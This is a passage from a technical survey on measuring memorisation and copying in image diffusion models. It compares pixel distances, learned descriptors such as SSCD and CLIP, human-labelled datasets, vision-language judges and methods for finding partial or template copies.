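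Alignment is more practical when all the pictures have a similar layout. In *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models*, Scardace, Puglisi and colleagues (2025) measured the similarity of brain scans with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows. They shifted and rotated each synthetic scan to fit the real one before calculating the score. SSIM was too slow to calculate for all 144.5 million pairs of real and synthetic scans, so they trained a network to predict the score after alignment.

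Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz (2025), in *LCMem*, tested how well the simpler methods detect altered copies. They altered face photographs and medical images with blur, noise, rotation, brighter colours, stronger contrast or JPEG compression. They set each method's threshold so that it would flag 5% of new pictures when searching the whole training set. At the strongest level of alteration, the mean squared pixel difference detected 33.5% of the copies, SSIM 40.8%, normalised cross-correlation 56.2% and pHash 56.9%. Normalised cross-correlation compares pixels after cancelling overall differences in brightness and contrast. The strongest alterations included rotation by 30 degrees and JPEG compression at quality 10, so these figures probably understate how well the methods would find cleaner copies.

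### When pixel evidence is strongest

Pixel evidence is most convincing when a detailed picture matches very closely as a whole and other reference images are much farther away. A small plain distance also limits how different any one part can be. With 16 equal tiles, no tile distance can exceed four times the plain distance. The Lotz portrait has a plain distance of 0.031, so no tile can differ by more than 0.124. At the extraction threshold of 0.15, a single tile could differ by as much as 0.6, so borderline matches need a tiled distance or a human check.

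Close pixel matches are also easy to verify, because anyone with both pictures can repeat the subtraction. A descriptor's score, by contrast, depends on how its developers trained the network. But a large pixel distance is weak evidence that a picture is new, because a mirrored copy can be as far from its source as an unrelated photograph.

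## Comparing images with learned descriptors

To find mirrored, shifted and other copies that pixel distances miss, evaluators compare descriptors, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from each picture. Developers train the network so that changes they want to ignore barely alter the list. The training therefore determines which pictures count as similar, and descriptors from differently trained networks can rank the same pairs of pictures in opposite orders.

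### From picture to descriptor

The descriptor most often used to score generated images is SSCD, short for Self-Supervised Copy Detection. Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, developed it at Meta so that photo-sharing sites could recognise pictures that moderators had already reviewed. The standard version works as follows:

1. The program resizes the picture so that its shorter side is 288 pixels long.
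2. A network called ResNet-50 produces a grid for each of 2,048 visual features. The grid records how strongly the feature appears in each part of the picture.
3. A pooling step reduces each grid to one number by averaging the cubes of its values and taking the cube root. For the values 0, 0, 0 and 4, this gives about 2.5, whereas the ordinary average is 1. A small but distinctive detail therefore counts for more.
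4. A final layer condenses the 2,048 numbers to 512, and the program scales the list so that its length as a vector is 1.

Evaluators usually compare two descriptors a and b by their cosine similarity, Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²). It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For example, if each descriptor had only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) would have a similarity of 0. A higher cosine similarity means a closer match, whereas a higher pixel distance means a poorer one.

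### How SSCD learns to recognise copies

Pizzi and colleagues count two pictures as copies only if they come from the same original image. The training needs no human labels, because the program makes the copies itself. Each round has five steps:

1. Take 4,096 pictures and make two altered versions of each. The changes include cropping, mirroring, blurring, new colours, rotation, compression, and added text or emoji.
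2. Compute descriptors for all 8,192 versions.
3. Penalise the network if a version is not much closer to its partner than to versions of other pictures.
4. Penalise it again if descriptors of different pictures lie close together.
5. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the total penalty.

The penalty in the third step, called InfoNCE, is −log(exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ)), where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between version i and its partner j, the sum runs over all other versions in the batch, and τ is 0.05. If the partner has a similarity of 0.9 and the only other picture has a similarity of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.0003. If the other picture's similarity is 0.85, the penalty rises to about 0.31. The small τ thus concentrates the training on pictures that the network might confuse.

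The fourth step uses a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the distance to the nearest descriptor of a different picture. Doubling that distance from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the penalty as much as doubling it from 0.5 to 1, so the penalty pushes the closest neighbours apart most strongly. This spreads the descriptors out, which makes it easier to use one threshold for all kinds of pictures.

In some training examples, the program also blends two pictures or pastes a rectangle from one into the other. The result counts as a copy of both, so the network trains on partial copies too.

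Pizzi and colleagues tested SSCD on DISC2021, a collection of one million reference images and 50,000 queries, of which 10,000 are altered copies of references. They scored each method by its micro average precision, which reaches 100 if a single threshold separates all the copies from everything else. SSCD scored 61.5, compared with 13.1 for SimCLR, the general-purpose method it is based on, and 32.2 for DINO, another general-purpose descriptor. When they added their changes to SimCLR one at a time, spreading out the descriptors helped most, raising the score from 33.0 to 50.4.

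The same change made the network worse at classifying pictures. Giving all photographs of cats similar descriptors helps with classification but hinders copy detection, which requires telling different photographs of cats apart.

SSCD also has weaknesses that matter for copying tests. It can give high scores to different photographs of the same landmark, and it is imprecise on pictures that contain only text. It often misses a copy that fills only a small part of a collage. Pizzi and colleagues designed it to produce a shortlist, and they note that high-precision matching often requires a further check.

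### CLIP, DINO and a test of ten descriptors

CLIP was trained on pictures and their captions, so its descriptors reflect subject matter. Two photographers' pictures of a dog on a beach may have very similar CLIP descriptors even though neither photographer copied the other. CLIP is suited to testing whether a generation recognisably evokes a famous painting, album cover or film, which is how De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025) use it in *The Persistence of Cultural Memory*. They count a similarity above 0.7 as recognition and measure visual reuse separately. In contrast, *On Copyright Risks of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) treats parts of a generation as substantially similar to a protected work if their CLIP similarity exceeds 0.85, which risks flagging a new drawing of the same subject.

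DINO learned without captions or class labels, by making a network's outputs agree for different crops of the same picture. Its descriptors respond to visual structure as well as to the kind of object, but it was not trained specifically to find copies.

Somepalli and colleagues compared ten descriptors on ten datasets to choose one for their study of Stable Diffusion. Five datasets contained real photographs, in which a match could be another view of the same building or another bird of the same species. The other five contained artificial copies. The researchers made some of these by pasting a patch or an object from one picture into another, and the rest by keeping part of a picture and having a diffusion model fill in what was missing.

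They scored each descriptor by mean average precision, which is 100 if every true match ranks above every false one. Averaging their published scores separately for the two kinds of dataset gives:

| Descriptor | Real photographs | Artificial copies | Average rank, all ten datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSCD | 32.6 | 83.7 | 4.2 |
| DINO with split product | 32.6 | 76.0 | 4.1 |
| Swin | 50.0 | 35.8 | 4.1 |
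| CLIP | 50.6 | 30.8 | 5.4 |

Somepalli and colleagues rate SSCD best on artificial copies and DINO best on average when used with a comparison rule called the split product. They rate Swin, a network trained to classify pictures, best on real photographs. Swin led on three of the five real-photograph datasets, although CLIP had a slightly higher mean.

The average rank is a poor guide for choosing a copy detector, because the two halves of the benchmark test different abilities. SSCD scored 2.0 on the bird dataset, the lowest of the ten descriptors. But photographs of different birds of the same species are not copies, so a copy detector need not match them. The artificial copies are closer to what an evaluator wants to find, though they probably favour SSCD somewhat, since its training also included pasted rectangles and altered colours.

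For the search through Stable Diffusion's training data, the researchers chose SSCD over DINO because it was much faster on 12 million images.

### The car, the tree and the split product

A single descriptor for a whole picture has difficulty with a collage. Somepalli and colleagues imagine a generated picture with a car taken from one photograph and a tree from another. An evaluator would want it to be close to both sources. But distances obey the triangle inequality:

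distance(car photo, tree photo) ≤ distance(generation, car photo) + distance(generation, tree photo)

If both distances on the right are small, the one on the left must be small too. The car photo and the tree photo would then count as similar, although they have nothing in common.

With cosine similarity, the size of the problem depends on the threshold. If a generation has a similarity of 0.9 with each of two sources, the sources must have a similarity of at least 0.62 (2 × 0.9² − 1) with each other. If unrelated photographs have a similarity of about 0, a collage of two can have a similarity of at most about 0.71 with both. For a collage of four, the limit is 0.5. A generation can therefore match both the car and the tree at a threshold of 0.5, but would fail to match at least one of them at 0.8.

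The split product avoids this limit. It divides each descriptor into chunks, compares each chunk with the corresponding chunk of the other descriptor, and keeps only the highest result. Suppose one chunk describes the left half of a picture and another the right half:

| | Left chunk | Right chunk |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Car | Tree |
| Car photo | Car | Road |
| Tree photo | Lawn | Tree |

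The generated image matches the car photo in the left chunk and the tree photo in the right chunk. The two photos don't match each other in either chunk, so their split product is low. DINO divides a picture into small squares, and each chunk is the list of numbers for one square.

Keeping the maximum also gives unrelated pictures more chances to match, since one similar patch of grass may be enough. Somepalli and colleagues found that the split product and the ordinary comparison often returned different but useful matches. The ordinary comparison was stricter about pixel-level likeness, but it is a less reliable measure of how much of a picture a model reused. When De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic made pairs that shared exactly 25% or 50% of their content, the SSCD scores varied considerably within each group.

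### Where to set the SSCD threshold

Researchers use SSCD with at least three thresholds, for different purposes:

| SSCD score | Meaning | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Candidate copy | 12 million training images |
| Above 0.7 | Memorised prompt | The training image that belongs to the prompt |
| Above 0.95 | Duplicate in the training data | Other training images |

Somepalli and colleagues chose a similarity threshold of 0.5 by looking at the results. They saw a significant amount of copying above it but did not report what share of those pictures were false positives. About 170 of their 9,000 generations scored above the threshold, few enough for people to inspect them all. The threshold is reasonable for selecting images for human inspection, but it would need a measured error rate to serve as an automatic definition of a copy.

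*How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) uses the 0.7 threshold, adopted from a 2024 paper by Yuxin Wen and colleagues. Kim, Kim and Lee used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 20 pictures for each of 446 prompts known from earlier extraction work. They called a prompt memorised if at least one picture scored above 0.7 against the prompt's training image, and 135 prompts met this criterion. Allowing 20 attempts makes the rule more lenient than the threshold suggests. If each picture had a 1% chance of a false match, independently of the others, a prompt would have an 18% chance of at least one. However, each picture was compared with only one reference, which leaves far fewer opportunities for a coincidental match than a search through 12 million.

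The 0.95 threshold is for finding repeated training images, which normally differ only in size, compression or small edits. It would miss many copies among generated images. One matching pair in a test by Chen and colleagues had an SSCD score of 0.68. Mirroring the generated picture lowered the score to 0.40, and hiding 10% of it lowered the score to 0.39. A single pair can't give a general error rate, but this one fell below the 0.5 threshold after changes that hardly affect what a person would recognise.

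Plain pictures can cause the opposite error, a high score without copying. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) used SSCD to compare pictures generated from 100,000 user prompts with about 400 million training images. Several apparent duplicates scored high only because the generated picture had a simple texture. This is probably because cropped, blurred and recoloured versions of one plain gradient look much like those of another, so training cannot teach the network to separate them. A larger reference set makes the problem worse because it contains more plain pictures.

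Subjects also differ in how much their pictures vary. Somepalli and colleagues tested a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes by subject. Theatre curtains, peacocks and bananas had the highest similarity scores, but the researchers found no exact copies among the high-scoring images they inspected. Classes whose training images resembled one another also tended to have higher scores for generated images, with a correlation of 0.6. The same score is therefore weaker evidence of copying for a curtain than for a street scene.

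One remedy is to correct each score for how easily the picture matches anything at all. Pizzi and colleagues subtract a multiple of the picture's average similarity to its nearest neighbours in a separate background collection:

adjusted score = similarity to reference − β × average similarity to background neighbours

With β set to 1, a sky that scores 0.75 against a reference and 0.70 against background pictures gets an adjusted score of 0.05. A portrait that scores 0.65 and 0.25 gets 0.40, so the correction moves the portrait above the sky. On DISC2021, the correction raised SSCD's result from 61.5 to 72.5. Like the calibrated pixel distance, it can hide real copies if the background collection contains similar pictures.

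Held-out pictures can help set an SSCD threshold, as they can for pixel distances, but the evaluator has to use the same reference set and SSCD version as in the test. Versions differ in their networks and training data, so a score of 0.5 may not indicate the same degree of similarity in each.

### The replication score

Researchers often summarise many generations in one number, the replication score R. In *FPAN*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) define it as the 95th percentile of each generation's highest SSCD similarity to any training image, so only the top 5% of generations score above it.

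Suppose 20 generations have these best-match scores, in order:

0.18, 0.20, 0.21, 0.23, 0.24, 0.25, 0.26, 0.27, 0.28, 0.30, 0.31, 0.32, 0.34, 0.35, 0.37, 0.39, 0.42, 0.48, 0.62, 0.97

Nineteen of the 20 scores, or 95%, are at most 0.62, so R is 0.62. Software that interpolates between neighbouring values would give 0.64. Reporting the average, 0.35, would hide the two highest scores.

Xu and colleagues write that R captures the worst copying, but R can miss copies if they are rare. If 4% of a model's generations were perfect copies and all the others scored below 0.4, R would also be below 0.4. In the list above, lowering the top score from 0.97 to 0.63 would leave R at 0.62, although the only near-certain copy would be gone. R measures how high the scores are near the top of the list, so it is best reported with the number of generations above a stated threshold.

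*Mitigate Replication and Copying in Diffusion Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines R more loosely, as the 95th percentile of the similarity between a training image and a generation, without mentioning the best match. A 95th percentile over all pairs would miss copying even if each generation closely copied one training image. With 10,000 training images and 10,000 generations, there are 100 million pairs, and only one in 10,000 would be a copy.

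Li and colleagues report an R of 0.662 for a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that they trained further on 10,000 LAION images. Xu and colleagues report 0.615 for a similar setup. The gap doesn't show that one model copied less, because the two teams drew their own random samples and may have used different versions of SSCD. Li and colleagues' method lowered R from 0.662 to 0.374. They describe this as reducing replication by 43.5%, but R is a similarity score, and the number of copies may have fallen by much more or much less.

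### D-Rep: asking people how much a picture copies

SSCD learned from crops, blurs and other edits that a program can make. A diffusion model can change a picture in other ways, for example by redrawing an object with slightly different details. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Image Copy Detection for Diffusion Models*, therefore built D-Rep, a dataset of 40,000 pairs, each with a real picture and a generated one. They searched 1.8 million user prompts for those most similar to LAION image titles, then ran the selected prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.5.

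Ten trained labellers then rated how far each generation replicated the real picture:

| Level | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| 0 (no replication) | 15.9% |
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% |
| 3 | 25.5% |
| 4 | 17.6% |
| 5 (total replication) | 6.9% |

Each labeller received 4,000 pairs and set aside about 600 doubtful ones, which the group decided by vote. In an example from Wang and colleagues, three people chose level 2, five chose level 3 and two chose level 4, so the label was 3. For the other roughly 34,000 pairs, the label is one person's confident judgement, which doesn't show how often a second person would agree. The labels also describe visible likeness, and the researchers paired pictures by the similarity of their texts, so a high level doesn't establish that the model learned from that particular picture.

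Wang and colleagues used 36,000 of the pairs to train a detector called PDF-Embedding. The name refers to probability density functions, because the network learns a distribution over levels for each pair rather than a single level. For a level 3 pair, the distribution peaks at level 3 and gives some weight to levels 2 and 4. The detector computes six descriptors for each picture, one per level, compares the two pictures at every level, and outputs the level with the highest similarity.

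They tested it on the remaining 4,000 pairs. The correlation in the table below is 100% if the scores rise in exact proportion to the human labels. The relative deviation is the average error as a share of the largest possible error. If the label is 3, the worst possible answer is 0, which counts as 100%. If the label is 5, an answer of 2 counts as 60%.

| Method | Correlation with labels | Relative deviation |
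|---|---|---|
| SSCD | 29.1% | 62.3% |
| CLIP | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| DINOv2, a later version of DINO | 39.0% | 32.9% |
| GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures | 47.3% | 38.7% |
| PDF-Embedding | 56.3% | 25.6% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that SSCD performs poorly on generated copies, which is a broader claim than their results support. Pizzi and colleagues trained SSCD to separate copies from everything else, not to distinguish a level 1 likeness from a level 3 one, and almost 60% of the pairs have levels 1 to 3. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from a low correlation over all six levels how many level 5 copies SSCD would miss.

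PDF-Embedding had an advantage because the same people labelled its training and test data. Much of its lead seems to come from those labels rather than from the probability curves. When the researchers trained a simpler network on D-Rep to maximise the correlation directly, it reached 54.4%, compared with 56.3% for PDF-Embedding, although its relative deviation was worse, at 40.1%. A correlation of 56.3% accounts for only about a third of the variation in the labels.

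### Combining three descriptors

In March 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed a detector that uses a small network to merge three image descriptors into one. The three describe small patches, subject matter (using CLIP) and texture. If the merged descriptors of two pictures have a similarity above 0.938, the detector classifies the pair as a copy. It then takes a weighted average of the three separate similarities, with weights of 0.24 for patches and 0.38 each for CLIP and texture. It classifies the pair as an exact copy if the average is above 0.970 and as a copy of style otherwise.

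These precise thresholds have a weak basis. Chen and colleagues chose 0.938 because it gave the highest accuracy on their own test set, where calling every pair a non-copy would be right 83% of the time. The 0.970 threshold separates exact copies from style copies perfectly, but the set contains only about 25 exact copies. The accuracy on new pictures is unknown without a fresh test set.

Chen and colleagues describe the merged score as stable when someone alters a picture. In one example, they applied ten kinds of change to a generated picture that had scored 0.974 against its match. Seven of the ten new scores fell below the detector's threshold of 0.938, including 0.886 after mirroring and 0.748 after hiding 10% of the picture, so the detector would not have flagged those versions as copies. For comparison, the second- to fifth-best matches for another generated picture scored between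 0.85 and 0.88.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes pictures as well as text and answers in words, so it can give reasons for calling two pictures similar. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CopyJudge*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o in a procedure modelled on a test from US copyright cases:

1. One instance of the model describes each picture's composition, themes, colours and other elements.
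2. Another removes elements that copyright probably doesn't protect, such as common patterns.
3. Three more instances compare what remains. Each gives a similarity score, a confidence and a reason, after seeing example pairs that people had scored.
4. They read one another's answers and may revise their own, for up to five rounds.
5. A final instance combines the answers into one score, and a threshold turns it into a verdict.

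Liu and colleagues tested the procedure on the 4,000 D-Rep test pairs, counting levels 4 and 5 as infringing. They also used 60 pictures based on ten cartoon characters and 60 based on ten artworks, choosing half of each set as infringing examples. For D-Rep, the table gives the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Method | D-Rep, F1 | Cartoons, correct out of 60 | Artworks, correct out of 60 |
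|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 42.3 | 31 | 30 |
| SSCD | 44.4 | 35 | 54 |
| PDF-Embedding | 57.1 | 37 | 49 |
| CopyJudge | 51.0 | 55 | 56 |

CopyJudge's clearest gain over SSCD is on cartoon characters. A picture of Mickey Mouse in a new pose may not closely match any existing picture, so SSCD can miss the copying, while a vision-language model can recognise the character. On artworks, CopyJudge leads by only two pictures. On D-Rep, neither the pixel distance nor SSCD does much better than flagging every pair, which would give an F1 of about 40. Every method's F1 also benefits from a threshold chosen to maximise it.

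A smaller experiment on 200 D-Rep pairs measured the effects of the steps separately. A single GPT-4o reached an F1 of 42.4. Adding the human-scored examples raised it to 48.4, while adding only the debate raised it to 43.5. The whole procedure reached 51.7. The comparison and debate take 75.6 of the 88.7 seconds per pair. At that speed, comparing one generation with 12 million training images would take about 34 years, so a descriptor has to find the candidates first.

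CopyJudge's written explanations are useful for checking its verdicts, but they can contradict its scores. For two pictures of colourful streets, people gave a similarity of 1 out of 5 and CopyJudge gave 4, even though its explanation said that the common scene made infringement less likely. For two pairs of portraits that people rated 5, it gave only 2. Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to poor recognition of real people and too much weight on composition. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

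Both CopyJudge and *AMCR* (2025), another automated system, label a pair as infringing when its similarity score passes a threshold. But D-Rep's labellers judged replication, not infringement, and the ten artworks include the *Mona Lisa* and Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus*, which are too old for copyright. A high score from such a system means that it found the kind of likeness that was rated highly in its examples and test labels.

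## Partial copies: templates, backgrounds and objects

When Somepalli and colleagues added "Canvas Wall Art Print" to random prompts, Stable Diffusion drew a particular sofa from its training data about 20% of the time. The artwork could be new each time, so the whole picture need not be a near-copy of anything.

A score for the whole picture can miss such copies because every new part counts against a match. Suppose a sofa and the wall behind it fill 30% of a picture and match a training image perfectly, while the other 70% differs by 0.4. The pixel distance is √(0.7 × 0.4²), or about 0.33, more than twice the threshold of 0.15. Descriptors have the same problem. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) reports an average SSCD score of 0.79 for copies of whole images but only 0.43 for partial copies, below the usual threshold of 0.5.

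### Templates and the masked distance

Webster found that many partial copies come from online shops. A shop may show the same furnished room dozens of times with a different carpet colour in each picture. A model trained on these pictures can learn the room as a fixed template and vary only the carpet. Webster calls the result a template verbatim, meaning a training image that the model reproduces largely intact, with unimportant variations in fixed places.

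With templates, many captions can each produce many versions of the picture, so comparing a generation only with the image that belongs to its caption may find nothing. Webster therefore labelled template copies in four steps:

1. Generate pictures from a caption with several seeds.
2. Use CLIP descriptors to find each picture's nearest neighbours in the English part of LAION-5B.
3. Make a mask, a grid with 0 where the versions of the template vary and 1 everywhere else.
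4. Measure the distance between each generation and its neighbours under the mask, and keep the smallest.

The masked distance is the minimum over j and k of ‖m ⊙ (xⱼₖ − gⱼ)‖², where gⱼ is the generation from seed j, xⱼₖ is its k-th nearest neighbour, m is the mask, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. If the carpet fills 30% of the picture and differs by 0.5, while everything else differs by 0.03, the plain distance is about 0.28. With the carpet masked out, the distance over the remaining pixels is 0.03.

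Masks also make false matches more likely. A mask that hid 95% of a picture would leave little to compare, so an evaluator should average over only the visible pixels and report how much of the picture they cover.

The masks were automatic, but Webster selected the pictures by hand. A picture had to have an extremely close neighbour even before masking, and it could not be a texture or have an all-white background. These criteria keep out false positives, but they favour templates in which only a small area varies, so a copied sofa under a large new painting might not have qualified.

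### Finding copies in one denoising step

Webster looked for prompts worth checking by running Stable Diffusion for a single denoising step. The model can often produce a memorised picture in that one step, whereas an ordinary prompt gives only a blurred blend of many pictures.

Webster turned this into two scores. The first is ‖σε − D(σε, c)‖², where ε is random noise, σ is its strength and D(σε, c) is the network's one-step prediction for caption c. It measures how much the network changes the noise, and a high score suggests memorisation. The evaluator needs the starting noise, which a closed service normally hides.

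The second score needs only the finished one-step pictures. The evaluator makes several with different seeds, marks the edges in each, and counts the positions where an edge appears in most of them. The count is higher for a memorised room, which has the same edges every time, than for blurs, which have few clear edges.

Webster calculated the first score for the captions of the 2 million most-duplicated images, then ranked the top 30,000 by the edge score. With four seeds, the edge score takes four runs of the network per caption. Carlini and colleagues made 500 full generations per caption, which would take 8,000 runs even at only 16 steps each, or 2,000 times as many by Webster's estimate. However, the edge score ranked some textures and plain backgrounds highly. Webster greatly improved precision by making 500 full generations for the top candidates and checking whether they repeated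 one another.

### Counts by model

Webster then counted copies from six models. In the table, an exact copy is a near-copy of the training image paired with the caption, and a retrieved copy is a near-copy of a different training image.

| Model | Duplicates removed before training? | Exact | Retrieved | Template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
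| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| OpenJourney | No | 73 | 14 | 29 |
| RealisticVision | No | 90 | 15 | 32 |

OpenJourney and RealisticVision are versions of Stable Diffusion 1 that other developers trained further, so they probably inherited many of their copies.

The counts are not copying rates, and the searches differed between models. For DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney, Webster reused prompts that had ranked highly for Stable Diffusion 1. Webster tried only about 100 of them on Midjourney, by hand, changing the number of steps until a copy appeared. This search would have missed a picture that only Midjourney had memorised.

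Templates make up 45 of the 153 copies from Stable Diffusion 1 (29%), but 21 of the 25 from Stable Diffusion 2 (84%). Removing duplicates seems to have worked much better against exact copies than against templates, since a room with a green carpet does not count as a duplicate of the same room with a red one. The two versions differ in other ways too, so deduplication may not explain the whole change. The figure of four exact copies from Stable Diffusion 2 is also uncertain, because Webster writes in the text that there were none.

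Webster's method missed some obvious copies, including the slightly different crops mentioned earlier. Webster also often saw patches of training images pasted into new positions, which a mask with fixed positions can't handle. One Midjourney picture fell just outside the threshold even though it hardly varied between generations.

A later audit shows how much the result depends on the choice of reference image. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) tested 1,576 Stable Diffusion 2 generations from prompts already known to cause copying, and 1,184 matched at least one of 164 candidate training images. Their test identified no memorised images when they compared each prompt's generations only with the image that belonged to its caption, but it selected 189 of 197 prompts when they compared the generations with all the candidates.

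### Scoring foreground and background separately

A template copy can reproduce anything from a plain wall to a copyrighted character. Di, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, therefore built a test called FB-Mem, which records which part of the picture matches:

1. A segmentation network separates the foreground from the background in both pictures.
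2. The program compares the whole pictures, then the two foregrounds, then the two backgrounds. It uses MS-SSIM, a version of the structural similarity index that works at several image sizes.
3. If the whole pictures pass the threshold, the result is a verbatim copy. If not, a matching foreground makes it a foreground copy, and failing that, a matching background makes it a background copy.

To choose the similarity measure, the researchers generated 1,500 pictures from 300 prompts known to cause copying and labelled each by hand. In a master's thesis with the same title, Di (2025) explains that a picture counted as verbatim only if it looked identical to a training image. The labeller checked up to ten of the most similar images before deciding.

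The researchers then compared each generation with 498 memorised training images, using whole-picture scores without segmentation. The first two rows of the table show the share of copies found when the threshold wrongly flags 1% of the pictures without copying. The last row uses thresholds from earlier work.

| | SSIM | MS-SSIM | SSCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copies found | 89.7% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
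| Template copies found | 30.0% | 85.6% | 99.3% |
| F1 for template copies, earlier thresholds | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

SSCD did best at separating template copies from pictures without copying when the threshold suited template copies, but it did poorly at the earlier thresholds. A whole-picture descriptor can therefore score a template copy higher than a picture without copying and still fail to flag it because the threshold is too high. The reference set was also small and contained only images already known to be memorised. In a search through millions of images, a lower threshold would let in many more accidental matches.

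Di and colleagues chose MS-SSIM largely for its speed. It compared one generation with about 500 images in 24 seconds, while SSCD took more than five minutes. But MS-SSIM compares the same positions in both images, so FB-Mem can miss a copied object that has moved.

FB-Mem can also overcount foreground copies. The published algorithm blanks out everything except the region it is comparing. If two unrelated objects each fill 10% of their pictures, the blanked pictures are identical over at least 80% of their area, which raises the score. A special rule covers only foregrounds that fill less than 3% or more than 97% of the picture. The number of foreground copies therefore means little until an evaluator compares it with the number from ordinary prompts. Di and colleagues ran 500 ordinary prompts as a control.

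For the main test, they generated five images from each of 500 memorised prompts. Many prompts produced pictures that matched several training images. With 20 pictures per prompt, a single prompt's output matched as many as 17 training images. One group of prompts named carpets from the American company Shaw Floors. Di used the same seed for six of these prompts, and each produced nearly the same 20 pictures in the same order. The seed apparently determined which memorised room appeared, and the name of the carpet made little difference.

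An evaluator who checks one generation against one training image can therefore miss most of the copying a prompt produces. But 17 matching files may not be 17 separately memorised pictures. If some show the same room with different carpets, counting templates better shows how much the model has memorised.

The separate scores also affect how successful attempts to remove copying appear. Di and colleagues tested methods that change the model's weights, and most eliminated over 90% of verbatim copies. Foreground copies persisted, so a test that counted only verbatim copies would have overstated the methods' success. Stable Diffusion 3 showed little copying on the same prompts, but it may have memorised pictures that it would copy in response to other prompts.

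### Locating the copied region from inside the model

FB-Mem needs the training image for comparison. *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), presents a method for locating copied regions without it. They call a copy of only part of a training image local memorisation. A copy of the whole image is then the special case in which the copied region fills the picture.

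Their method uses cross-attention, the part of the network that links each patch of the picture to each piece of the prompt. The text encoder adds an end marker to the prompt. By the last denoising step, attention to this marker is normally very low for the patches of an ordinary picture, but it remains high for the copied patches of a memorised one. The pattern is called "bright ending" because the copied patches show up as bright areas on a map of the attention values. The researchers saw it across 9,600 generations, half of them from memorised prompts.

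The attention map can serve as a mask, with larger weights for patches that are more likely to be copied. Chen, Liu and colleagues used it to improve a similarity test. They compared three versions on partial copies that they had labelled by hand:

| Measure | F1 on partial copies |
|---|---|
| SSCD, threshold 0.5 | 0.940 |
| SSCD with plain pixel distance | 0.991 |
| SSCD with masked pixel distance | 0.995 |

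Almost all of the gain came from adding the pixel distance, so these results are weak evidence of how accurate the masks are. SSCD's F1 of 0.940 is far above the 0.34 that Di and colleagues measured, although both teams used prompts from the same collection. The teams labelled the pictures separately and used different reference images, so it is hard to give a general error rate for partial copies.

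The mask brought a larger improvement to a second test, which flags memorised generations by how strongly the prompt changes the network's noise predictions. At a false positive rate of 1% and with all 50 steps, the mask raised the share of partial copies detected from 56.0% to 92.6%.

Later researchers compared their maps directly with the known outlines of copied regions. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (Kim and Lee, 2026) looks for pixels that have stopped varying. In its example, two models produce pictures that can each vary in 64 independent ways. The variation is spread over the picture in the first model but confined to a patch of 8 by 8 pixels in the second, where the other 4,032 pixels hardly change. A measure of total variety would give both models the same result, although only the second has a fixed template.

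*JaRS* (Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) adds a small constant to the half-denoised picture and measures how far the network's prediction shifts. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the prediction typically shifted by 0.89 of the added amount outside a copied template but by only 0.41 inside it. The paper scores its maps of the copied region by dividing their overlap with the true region by the combined area of the two. On template copies from this model, JaRS scored 0.97 out of 1, compared with 0.90 for the best version of Kim and Lee's method.

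### When is a shared background a copy?

The white background of a product photograph, like a plain blue sky, can match thousands of training images without being evidence that any of them was copied. This causes trouble for automatic methods such as JaRS, which can mark plain studio backgrounds as memorised because the network predicts them confidently whether or not it has memorised a picture. When Mahajan and colleagues added ordinary pictures to the template copies, the overlap score fell to 0.62, compared with 0.5 for a method that marked nothing. They had to add a first step that decides whether a picture contains any copying, which raised the score to 0.98.

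Press photographs are less clear-cut. Somepalli and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion a caption about the model Rosie Huntington-Whiteley at the 2015 Vanity Fair Oscar party. The closest match was a photograph from the 2017 party, which shared only the background. Photographers at such events take many pictures against the same backdrop, so Stable Diffusion may have learned the backdrop without memorising any one photograph. An evaluator could measure how closely two photographers' pictures of the backdrop match each other. If the generated image matches one photograph much more closely than that, including its shadows and framing, copying is the better explanation.

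Sellers often show wall art above a sofa, but the particular sofa in an image can still be a copy. A model that drew a different sofa each time would only be following the sellers' convention, whereas Stable Diffusion repeatedly drew the same one. Perhaps many sellers had pasted their prints into the same stock photograph of a room. That would explain why the model learned the sofa so well and would make the original file hard to identify, but the match still wouldn't be a coincidence.

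Well-chosen controls can help to separate the two. Majhi and Bagchi first tested whether generations resembled their caption's own image more than random images. This test wrongly identified 596 of 2,365 control images as memorised, because a caption describes its image, and any picture of a sofa looks more like another sofa than like a random photograph. They then used a stricter test, which checked whether the similarity was higher than the level typical of captions whose images the model had not memorised.

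For a shared background, the controls should be images that follow the same convention, such as other advertisements for wall art. Majhi and Bagchi did something similar for Stable Diffusion 2 by giving each family of templates its own controls. Their test selected 27 of 56 families. For the other 29, it could not distinguish copying from the normal resemblance between pictures of that kind.

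## Extraction tests: how much a model can be made to reproduce

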